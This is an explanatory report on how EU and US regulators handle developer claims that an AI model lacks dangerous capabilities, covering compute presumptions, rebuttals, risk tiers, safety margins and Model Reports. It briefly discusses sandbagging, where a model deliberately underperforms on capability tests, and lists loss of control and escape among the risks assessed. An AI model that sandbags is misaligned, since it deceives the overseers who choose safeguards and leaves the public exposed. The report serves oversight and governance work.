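# How Regulators and Codes of Practice Treat Claims That an AI Model Lacks Dangerous Capabilities

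## What an inability finding is and which rules apply to it

An inability finding is a developer's conclusion that an AI model lacks a specific dangerous capability. Developers of the most capable models often base release decisions on such findings. The European Union and three US states now have rules that affect how developers reach these findings and what they must disclose about them.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could give expert help with a biological weapon. Its staff write 100 tasks drawn from relevant laboratory work. Before testing, they decide that a model that can complete 60 of them would need stronger safeguards than the company's other products have. The level of ability represented by that score is called a capability threshold. The model completes 45 tasks, so the company concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it with ordinary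 safeguards.

If the result had been 65 instead of 45, the company's own policy would have required stricter filters on biology questions, tighter limits on who may use the model, better protection against theft, or a delay. At 45 it requires none of these. Because the company chose its safeguards on the assumption that the model had little dangerous capability, they would provide little protection if the finding were wrong.

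### Why a failed test proves little

Success in a capability test is more informative than failure. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, and a sceptic can inspect the output. A failure has several possible explanations, and inability is only one of them.

An inability finding can be wrong because of weak elicitation. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test, for example with tools, better prompts or further training. A model that fails when given only a bare question may succeed when it can search the literature, run code and try twenty times. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and how far it falls short depends on how hard the testers worked. An inability finding can also be wrong because of sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. The score may then be misleading even if the testers did everything right.

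The test itself may also be too easy to fail, or unlike the real activity. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both benign and harmful applications, with the US government's testing centre and ran it on roughly 30 leading models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models generally answered about 50% correctly and the best reached roughly 67%. A score of 67% does not show whether such a model would get a novice through a synthesis that goes wrong halfway. That takes a further argument about how the questions relate to the real activity. Scale also keeps the questions private, because models overfit to widely distributed tests and score above their real ability. For an inability finding, that flaw errs on the safe side, but most of the others do not.

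A finding describes a model as it was when tested, but the model may gain capabilities as developers continue to change it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary rulebook for companies subject to the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists changes that can require a company to revisit its conclusions. These include further training, access to additional tools and allowing the model to use more computing power to answer.

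The usual remedy for all this is a safety margin, a distance kept between the measured result and the threshold to allow for error and later gains. In its simplest form, with a score *s*, a threshold *T*, an allowance *e* for what the testers failed to elicit and an allowance *g* for later gains, the finding stands only if

*s* + *e* + *g* < *T*.

In the example, *s* is 45 and *T* is 60. If the company's staff think that better elicitation might have added 10 tasks and that a year of upgrades might add 8, the sum is 63, and the finding fails even though the raw score was 15 below *T*. Companies that sign the Code must include such a margin, taking into account under-elicitation, later improvements and the track record of similar assessments. The Code gives no figure for the margin, which has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". A weakness of this method is that the testers themselves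 estimate *e*, the amount of capability they failed to find.

### Three conclusions that look alike

The plain inability finding is a factual claim that the model is below a capability threshold, and the developer has to support it with evidence. For each of the main risks, the Code says a signatory (a company that has signed it) must define at least one systemic risk tier that its model has not reached. A systemic risk tier is the Code's version of a capability threshold, and a systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A signatory therefore always has at least one inability finding to defend, however capable its model is.

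"We cannot rule out that the model is above the threshold" is weaker, and in a sense it is the absence of a finding. A developer that says this and applies the stronger safeguards has made a precautionary classification, treating the model as above the threshold because it cannot show that the model is below. Wrongly classifying a model as below the threshold puts a dangerous model on the market with ordinary safeguards, whereas unnecessary precaution costs the developer money and leads filters to block biologists' harmless questions. The Code's recitals endorse precaution where the scientific data do not permit a complete assessment, but its provisions on risk tiers contain no separate category for an undecided result. The safety margin therefore has to account for that uncertainty.

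A developer that claims its model is no more dangerous than one already accepted is making a comparison, so it need not show where the threshold lies or that its tests were good in absolute terms. The older model's risk must have been acceptable, and the new model must resemble it closely enough. The Code has a formal version of this comparison, the "similarly safe or safer model", which excuses a signatory from some duties. It also has a cruder version, which exempts a model from the commitment on securing models against theft if the model is less capable than at least one whose parameters anyone can download. The comparison saves effort, but if the developer was wrong about the older model, the same error carries over to the new one.

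Which model the finding describes is a separate question from all three. The claim that a model cannot help with a weapon is about the bare model, while the claim that a product will not help with one may rest entirely on safeguards (training that makes the model refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on access). Both claims can be true and can justify a release, but a user who gets around a filter gains a great deal if the model has the ability and nothing if it lacks it. Testers can easily confuse the two claims. If the company in the example ran its 100 tasks on the version that customers get, some of the 55 failures may have been refusals, and a version without refusal training might have completed 70 tasks. The Code requires signatories to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk of the fully elicited model. They must do this in the Model Report, where they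 explain to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI) why the risks are acceptable.

### Four questions for any regime

In the example, the same company wrote the test, set the threshold, ran the model and drew the conclusion. The rules leave much of that arrangement in place. Signatories of the Code define their own tiers, and the American state laws have large developers publish frameworks that cover several topics, including the company's risk thresholds. But the rules can change how much other people are able to scrutinize the conclusion, and four questions help show whether they do.

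- What must the developer write down about the finding, and who gets to read it?
- How must the developer justify it: is the score enough, or does the rule also call for the elicitation method, the margin and the remaining doubts?
- Does anyone outside the company check it, with what access to the model?
- Can anyone contest it, and does a successful challenge change what happens to the model?

A regime can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may require a developer to publish pages of reasoning when officials lack the staff to test it. A government laboratory may have excellent testers but no power to act on what they find.

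### The regimes as of December 2026

| Regime | Legal force | Compute trigger | Revenue trigger | Receiving authority | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Binding | Presumption above 10^25 operations | None | AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act | As under the Act | None | AI Office | Published 10 July 2025 |
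| California SB 53 | Binding | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Office of Emergency Services | Signed September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding once in force | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Enacted December 2025; amended March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 |
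| Illinois SB 315 | Binding once in force | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Enacted mid-2026; in force 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| CAISI (United States) | None; companies take part voluntarily | None made public | None made public | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Testing framework finalised August 2026 |
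| UK AISI (United Kingdom) | None; no regulation to enforce | None | None | UK AISI | No statutory dates |

The compute triggers count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough measure of its capability that is easy to obtain before any testing. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and only creates a presumption. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it on the assumption that 5 to 15 companies would come under the systemic-risk duties. They warned in an accompanying statement that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

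The EU dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the year between the first two dates, companies had to have their reasoning for inability findings ready, but the Commission could not yet use its powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall.

The Code is voluntary, although the Act behind it is binding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the one that matters here. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta publicly refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation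 and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), providers outside the Code "need to demonstrate compliance through other means". For signatories, the European Commission (2025) undertook to focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, so they know roughly what form their inability findings must take. A non-signatory such as Meta has to work out for itself what would satisfy the AI Office, and it has not committed to the Code's devices, including the unreached tier and the safety margin.

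*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds the definitions in the three state laws nearly identical. All three concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list covers a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing certain serious crimes, including cyberattacks, without supervision, and escaping control. Harm from information that is already public does not count, so a developer can concede that its model repeats textbook material and still deny that it poses a catastrophic risk. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose models pass the compute trigger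 and whose revenue exceeds $500 million. Only Illinois requires an independent audit.

California's law is the only one of the three already in operation. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's original act differed markedly from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two (IAPP, *The new frontier*, 2026).

The federal government might still displace all three. By late November 2026, federal attempts to override state AI laws consisted of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the state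 laws contain. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one of the bill's two sponsors was reworking it to override only weaker state laws.

The last two rows of the table cover testing bodies that have no law of their own to apply. CAISI began the year as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* notes that the agency has a part in the government's scheme for testing models before deployment. The scheme is voluntary, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the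 scheme's text. The agency's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, also depends on companies handing over their models voluntarily. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked for new models from OpenAI and Anthropic to go through American review first.

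## Arguing that a model falls outside the EU's systemic-risk rules

The EU's systemic-risk duties cover only some general-purpose AI models, and a provider can argue that its model is not one of them. (Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name.) If the argument succeeds, the provider must still document the model and respect copyright, but it does not have to assess systemic risk or produce a Model Report. No other finding under the European rules that a model lacks a capability removes as many duties at once.

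### The presumption and the duty to notify

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is hard to establish before anyone has tested the model, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, has the same figure.

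The definition is relative, and the European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it expects the level to move as capabilities increase. A provider contesting its classification therefore has to compare its model with the best models at the time of notification, most of which other companies built, rather than with a fixed limit like a capability threshold that a company sets for itself.

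A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts, and to notify then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting, even after release, because any further training it does adds to the model's total. The other trigger for notification is a large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission sets the threshold for such modifications at a third of the original model's training compute.

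The notification includes the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider arrived at it. The provider has to discuss what the model can do only if it wants to contest the classification.

### How a rebuttal proceeds

Under Article 52(2), a provider may send arguments with its notification to show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs these filings to the AI Office through EU SEND, a confidential document platform. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. It must give reasons for either decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps.

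The provider bears the burden of proof. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission rejects arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated where the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, so an inconclusive case fails. In effect, the Act makes a precautionary classification for the provider, which the Code's provisions on risk tiers do not do.

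The guidelines appear to make the test stricter still. When a provider claims that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, the European Commission will ask whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a word that Article 52 does not use. A provider could dispute the stricter wording, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will enforce the Act according to its own reading. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines say more about contesting a classification than the earlier working paper did. They still leave officials a lot of discretion. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) calls the criteria for a rebuttal "qualitative and discretionary".

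Filing arguments does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the systemic-risk duties will have applied since the model met the condition for classification, which for most providers is when it passed 10^25 operations. A provider that stopped work on its risk assessment while waiting may then be in breach. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision.

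Even after the Commission accepts a provider's argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information it gave turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission may then reverse its decision. This partly covers improvements that a developer makes after testing.

### What the Commission accepts as evidence

A provider that claims its model lacks high-impact capabilities should report what it knows about the model's abilities, including benchmark results. Because providers often notify the European Commission before training the model, the Commission also accepts forecasts of its capabilities, such as those from scaling analyses, in which a developer trains a series of smaller models and extrapolates from their scores.

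The guidelines "strongly" advise providers to add any other information that bears on capability, including the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how the provider selected and processed the data, and the tools and input length the model is expected to handle.

But the guidelines don't specify a benchmark or a score. Their paragraphs on rebuttal also don't call for a safety margin, a standard of elicitation or outside testing, so a provider could submit weakly elicited results and the Commission would have to spot the problem itself. The "manifestly" test gives some protection, since officials can reject a case that depends on a narrow gap between the model and competing models.

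A provider may concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and still claim that it presents no systemic risk, but the European Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for that claim. In its view, a model with such mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and reduce, though the mitigations can help it meet those duties. The claim must therefore rest on the model without its safeguards. The Commission's guidelines give no example of a successful claim, and it is unclear what one would contain.

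### An invented example: a science model

In a hypothetical case, a company plans a model for laboratory scientists. It will train the model on genome sequences, chemistry papers and laboratory protocols, using 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the presumption's threshold. The model will answer questions in text. The company claims that the model's general ability will be weak because it will know little about law, history or ordinary programming.

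The company might first argue that this is not a general-purpose model, which would free it from the general duties as well. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, but it makes an exception for models competent only at a narrow set of tasks. Its examples include models that transcribe speech, play chess or simulate weather. A model that can discuss most of biology and chemistry is probably too versatile to qualify, so the company turns to Article 52(2).

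The provider finishes its compute estimate on 1 March and must notify the European Commission by 15 March. Its notification includes forecasts based on two smaller models trained on the same kind of data.

| Test (score out of 100) | At 10^23 operations | At 10^24 operations | Forecast at 2 × 10^25 | Best models on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 31 | 38 | 47 | 88 |
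| Biology and chemistry | 55 | 70 | 90 | 86 |

The forecasts assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds 7 points to the general score and 15 to the science score. Going from 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 is a twentyfold increase, or about 1.3 tenfold steps (log₁₀ 20 ≈ 1.3), so the general score rises by about 9 points and the science score by about 20. Two smaller models are weak evidence for a trend, and scores cannot keep rising at the same rate as they approach 100, so a careful company would train more small models and report the uncertainty.

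The general result strongly supports the company's case. A gap of 41 points is too large for better prompting to close easily, and the narrow training data explain it. The science result could defeat the case, because it puts the model ahead of the best models on the market in the field that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The Act refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the guidelines do not specify whether a model has to match them in every field or only in one dangerous field. If one field is enough, weak general ability does not help the company. Its case would be much stronger if its data came from astronomy and its forecast for biology and chemistry were 40.

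Other evidence would do little to help the company's case. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens and a rule that only vetted laboratories may buy access are mitigations, so they do not show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Test scores from a version trained to refuse dangerous questions would not distinguish refusal from inability. The size of the training run counts slightly against the company because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, although twice the threshold is less damaging than twenty times.

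Removing papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data is harder to classify. The company would call it a safeguard in its publicity, but it changes what the model can do, and the guidelines list data curation among the facts relevant to capability. It should therefore give the company's argument some support if tests show that the model lacks the knowledge, even when it can search the literature.

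The systemic-risk duties apply until the Commission accepts the company's arguments. Suppose training runs at a steady pace from 1 April to 31 July, so the model passes 10^25 operations around 1 June, and the Commission accepts the arguments on 1 October. The duties then apply for four months. If the company wants to start selling the model in September, it has to do the work it is arguing is unnecessary.

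### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also bring a model under the systemic-risk duties by designating it under Article 52(4), either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 90*). It has to apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists some of these, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission also lists capability evaluations, the number of users and the tools available to the model. Because training compute is only one criterion, the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. It can also designate a model whose rebuttal it has already accepted.

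The burden is different here, because no duties apply until the Commission concludes that the model qualifies and informs the provider. If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the Commission can also designate its model, but the duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. Under Article 52(5), the request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The release of much more capable models might qualify.

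Article 52(5) does not cover a provider whose rebuttal failed or one that never attempted a rebuttal. If the company in the example lost in October 2026 and its model was mediocre by 2028, the model would no longer meet the definition of high-impact capabilities, but nothing in Article 52 would entitle the company to a second hearing. Article 52 also does not let competitors or members of the public contest the acceptance of a rebuttal. The scientific panel can raise an alert, but only if it learns enough about the model to suspect a problem.

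### No known decisions

No provider is publicly known to have used the rebuttal procedure, and no decision accepting or rejecting such arguments appears to be public. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protection, but the Commission does not seem to have published one. Outsiders could learn little even from a complete list about which models had been found to lack dangerous capabilities. A model might be missing because the Commission accepted a rebuttal, because the model never crossed the threshold, or because its provider failed to notify the Commission, and the Article does not require the Commission to publish its reasons.

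The silence has plausible explanations. The procedure saves a provider no work until its argument succeeds, and a company that competes at the frontier has little desire to prove that its model is behind. Some disputes may also be resolved in private discussions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies. The Office issued its first formal requests for information only on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

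### Is compute the wrong test?

The obvious objection to Article 51 is that training compute is a poor proxy for capability. The European Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", although it says this about the lower figure of 10^23 operations. A company can use a lot of compute on narrow data and get a model with weak general ability, or use better algorithms and get a strong model with less compute.

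The threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that it dates from 2023 and expected tens of models to pass it within months. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July of that year, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52 already contained one.

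Defenders of the presumption can reply that it only determines who has to make the case. This reply has considerable merit, because capability remains the legal test and the provider holds the relevant training records and test results. Compute is a crude measure, but it does less harm when used to start an inquiry than to decide one, and it is one of the few things anyone can know about a model before it exists.

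However, the reply makes the current procedure sound better than it is. The duties apply throughout the inquiry, so the compute proxy burdens even a provider that wins. The Commission also considers the size of the training run when it judges whether the presumption was sound, so compute counts as evidence against a provider that argues compute misrepresents its model.

Models below the compute threshold are the larger problem. The provider of a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations has no duty to notify the Commission, so it never has to defend a finding that the model lacks dangerous capabilities unless officials or the scientific panel notice the model. Raising the threshold, as France and Germany wanted, would exempt more weak models but also miss more strong ones, which is the more dangerous error.

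Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) describes six reports from the Commission's research arm that provide groundwork for this, covering compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and other subjects. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi wrote that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update. A benchmark trigger could bring the model at 8 × 10^24 operations under the rules, but only after its provider had trained and tested it, and only if the provider had tried hard enough to draw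 out its capabilities.

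## The EU Model Report and the case for a finding below a risk tier

A provider whose model comes under the systemic-risk duties must show that the model's risks are acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how signatories do this in its Safety and Security Chapter. They define risk tiers, test the model, decide whether its risks are acceptable and explain the decision to the AI Office in a Model Report.

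### Four compulsory risks and their tiers

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever it built the model to do:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model could make an attack or accident with such materials much easier to bring about or much more harmful.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
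- Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A signatory can't drop one of the four risks just because it is confident that its model doesn't pose that risk. For each one, it has to write scenarios of how the harm might happen, gather background information, run tests, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

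Measure 4.1 requires tiers for each of the four risks. For other risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, although a signatory may add other measures, such as what the model tends to do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so a company whose new model exceeds the highest tier has to define a higher one and argue that the model falls below it.

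A finding that a model is below a risk tier is separate from a finding that its risk is acceptable. Suppose a company has a lower biological tier for models that can help a novice and a higher one for models that can help a specialist. Its new model has reached the lower tier, and the company considers the risk acceptable because of its filters and access limits. The finding that the model is below the higher tier explains why the company has not adopted that tier's stricter safeguards.

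The signatory records its tiers in a Framework, a standing document that covers all its models. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the AI evaluator METR, shows what one might look like for a hypothetical developer. The Framework must justify the tiers and describe the safeguards each would require. It must also estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. An official can compare this forecast with the finding. A signatory that expects to reach the next tier in four months will struggle to defend an assessment that allows for almost no improvement.

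The Code requires measurable risk tiers but doesn't provide the tests to measure them. A report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for the four risks as still in development, so for now a company has to write its own tests or adapt someone else's.

### How hard the company has to test

Suppose a company sets a biological tier at 60% on a test of 200 laboratory tasks. Its staff test a version of the model without refusal training, and it completes 82 tasks, or 41%. Whether that score can support an inability finding depends on the quality of the testing.

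Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as the test setting permits. The company's result would lack it if a software fault had ended 20 attempts early and staff had counted them as failures. External validity means the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Written tasks may poorly represent months of laboratory work, and the company can address this by documenting the differences. A result is reproducible if other people get consistent results using the same data, methods and conditions.

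Measure 3.2 calls for open-ended testing in addition to a fixed set of tasks, so that staff can look for abilities and behaviour they did not anticipate. It also lists human uplift studies as an example method. These compare how well people do a task with and without the model. They cost far more than a question-and-answer test but come closer to measuring the risk that the finding concerns.

Appendix 3.2 addresses weak elicitation by requiring techniques that are at least state of the art, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools, better prompts and further training. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted practice among providers, so a provider can't defend weak elicitation by pointing out that its competitors test the same way.

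The appendix adds two minimum requirements. Testers must at least match the elicitation ability of the misusers in the company's own risk scenarios, and they must test the model with tools and software that match what it is likely to have in normal use. If the scenario involves an amateur with a subscription, good prompts and publicly available tools may satisfy the first requirement. If it involves a well-funded group that has stolen the model, testers should expect the group to retrain it. Because the company writes the scenarios, it can make the first requirement easier to meet by writing modest ones, although the state-of-the-art standard still applies.

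The Code covers sandbagging in less detail. Its glossary counts sandbagging as a form of deception, and testers must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of it. They can train the model further on similar tasks, which may bring out an ability that it does not show when simply asked. They can also inspect the model's written reasoning, where that reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing. The Code does not require proof that a model performed at its best, and no known test could provide that proof for every model.

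Testers need adequate resources to address both problems. Appendix 3.4 calls for teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. The teams must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal computations and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power to repeat tests and enough engineers to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. A company may therefore argue for less, but it would need to explain why a period as short as three days was enough.

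These standards apply to the full assessment that a signatory must complete before putting the model on the market. During development, the signatory also runs lighter, often automated checks that need not meet the standards. A low score on one of these checks is a reason to continue development but cannot by itself justify release.

The recitals, which guide interpretation of the Code, say that a provider will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method is enough for the risk to be "conclusively ruled out". This exception is sensible when a model lacks something that the harm requires. If a model could not follow a two-step instruction even with extensive help, an expensive study of whether it can run a cyberattack would be wasteful.

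The exception is narrow, because the provider has to rule out the systemic risk itself, which is harder than showing that a model is below a tier. The company whose model scored 41% could not rely on it, because the model completes too many of the tasks, and a simpler test would only add to the uncertainty. Most models under these rules are also among the most capable in the world, so few of them will fail at something elementary. A company could misuse the exception by using a weak test to show that it did not need a strong one, but the AI Office could object that the weak test did not rule out the risk "conclusively".

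### A finding with two points to spare

The company still needs the safety margin that Measure 4.1 requires. The margin must allow for possible under-elicitation, later capability gains, and users defeating the safeguards, though the last of these does not matter for a claim about the model without its safeguards.

Suppose that in the last week of testing, better tools raised the model's score from 37% to 41%. The score was still rising when the testers stopped, and they estimate that more work could have added up to 8 points. The company's earlier models gained between 5 and 9 points in the six months after release, so it allows 9 points for later gains. With the formula from the first section, the calculation is

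41 + 8 + 9 = 58 < 60.

The measured score was 19 points below the risk tier. Subtracting the two allowances, which total 17 points, leaves a margin of 2 points, so the finding still holds.

The Code does not specify whether a 2-point margin is enough. An official could start by checking the company's record. If outside users got 11 points more from its previous model than its own testers did, an allowance of 8 for the new model looks too low. An allowance of 11 would bring the total to 61, which is too high to support the finding.

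The number of tasks is a further problem. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the relevant laboratory work, the standard error of the score (the typical size of the error due to the choice of tasks) is

√(0.41 × 0.59 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 34% to 48%. Adding the 17 points of allowances to the top of that range gives 65%, which is above the tier. To reduce the uncertainty to 2 points either way, the company would need about 2,300 tasks. Running the same 200 again would reduce the effect of chance in the model's answers but not the effect of which tasks the company happened to choose.

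The glossary mentions sample size and statistical significance as ways to show internal validity, and the margin has to reflect uncertainty in the assessment, so an official would have good grounds for asking about this. The company could reply that its allowances are already cautious and that the three errors are unlikely to all reach their upper limits at once. That reply has some force, but the company would need to calculate how likely the combined error is. To avoid that work, it could classify the model in the higher tier as a precaution and adopt that tier's safeguards.

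### What the company must put in the report

Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. The company in the example therefore has to disclose the 8 and the 9 as well as the 41, and should explain where they came from. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and say whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

The same Measure requires the company to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A numerical margin lets the company state them exactly. If nothing else changes, the finding fails once the estimate of under-elicitation reaches 10 points, the estimate of later gains reaches 11 points, or a repeat of the test gives 43%. If the company wrote only that it would reconsider if capabilities "increase significantly", the AI Office would have little to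 hold it to.

Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to provide all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, so it can't submit only the tests that the model failed. The signatory must also describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare the model's scores with human scores where applicable.

The report must compare the risk with and without safeguards, so the company can't give only the score of its customer version. That score might be 9% because the customer version refuses most of the tasks. The report must also list the topics that the company intends the model to refuse, which helps an official tell refusal from inability. That list is part of a wider specification of how the model should behave. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, the Code formalises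 a practice that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already adopted.

For each relevant test, the signatory must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random sampling prevents the signatory from choosing the most reassuring ones, but five samples can easily miss a problem. If a software fault had spoiled a tenth of the attempts, five samples would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including a spoiled one, while 50 samples would have a chance of over 99%. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, so the first five are most useful for deciding whether to ask.

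The report must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, which lets the AI Office check the allowance for later gains. If the company expects to add a search tool and run two more rounds of training, an official can ask whether the 9-point allowance covers both.

Companies keep more detailed records, including full descriptions of the tests and the key decisions in the risk assessment, and hand them over only on request. They must keep the test descriptions for at least ten years after release. Small and medium-sized companies may submit a less detailed Model Report as far as their size requires it.

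### Release does not wait for approval

Under Measure 7.7, a signatory gives the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report is unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The chapter does not make the model's release conditional on the AI Office reading the report or agreeing with it. The signatory decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the Commission can use its enforcement powers later if it disagrees.

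A signatory may also submit the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification, the margin and the conditions for failure, as well as any information about technical developments that could change the risks from AI more widely. The signatory can leave the test results, elicitation methods and random samples for the full report.

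If the company in the example releases its model on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report could arrive as late as 22 March. Until then, the AI Office would know that the company had allowed 8 points for under-elicitation but might not know how its staff had tried to elicit the model's abilities. Customers would already be using the model by the time the report arrived. If the company had released the model's parameters for download, a recall would not remove copies people had already made.

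The AI Office should see the tiers a little earlier. A signatory has to finish its Framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office access within five business days of finishing it. If this is the company's first model, officials would have about a week before launch to question the choice of 60%. They would have longer if the company followed the other deadline, four weeks after it notifies the Commission that the model meets the condition for systemic risk, because that notification often comes before or during training.

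In *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) expected companies to start preparing the first Model Reports in spring 2026, several months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. He argues that documentation makes a company's claims about risk auditable and lets regulators elsewhere use them. That is a reasonable case for a detailed report even without prior approval, but it depends on someone auditing the claims.

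### When the finding needs another look

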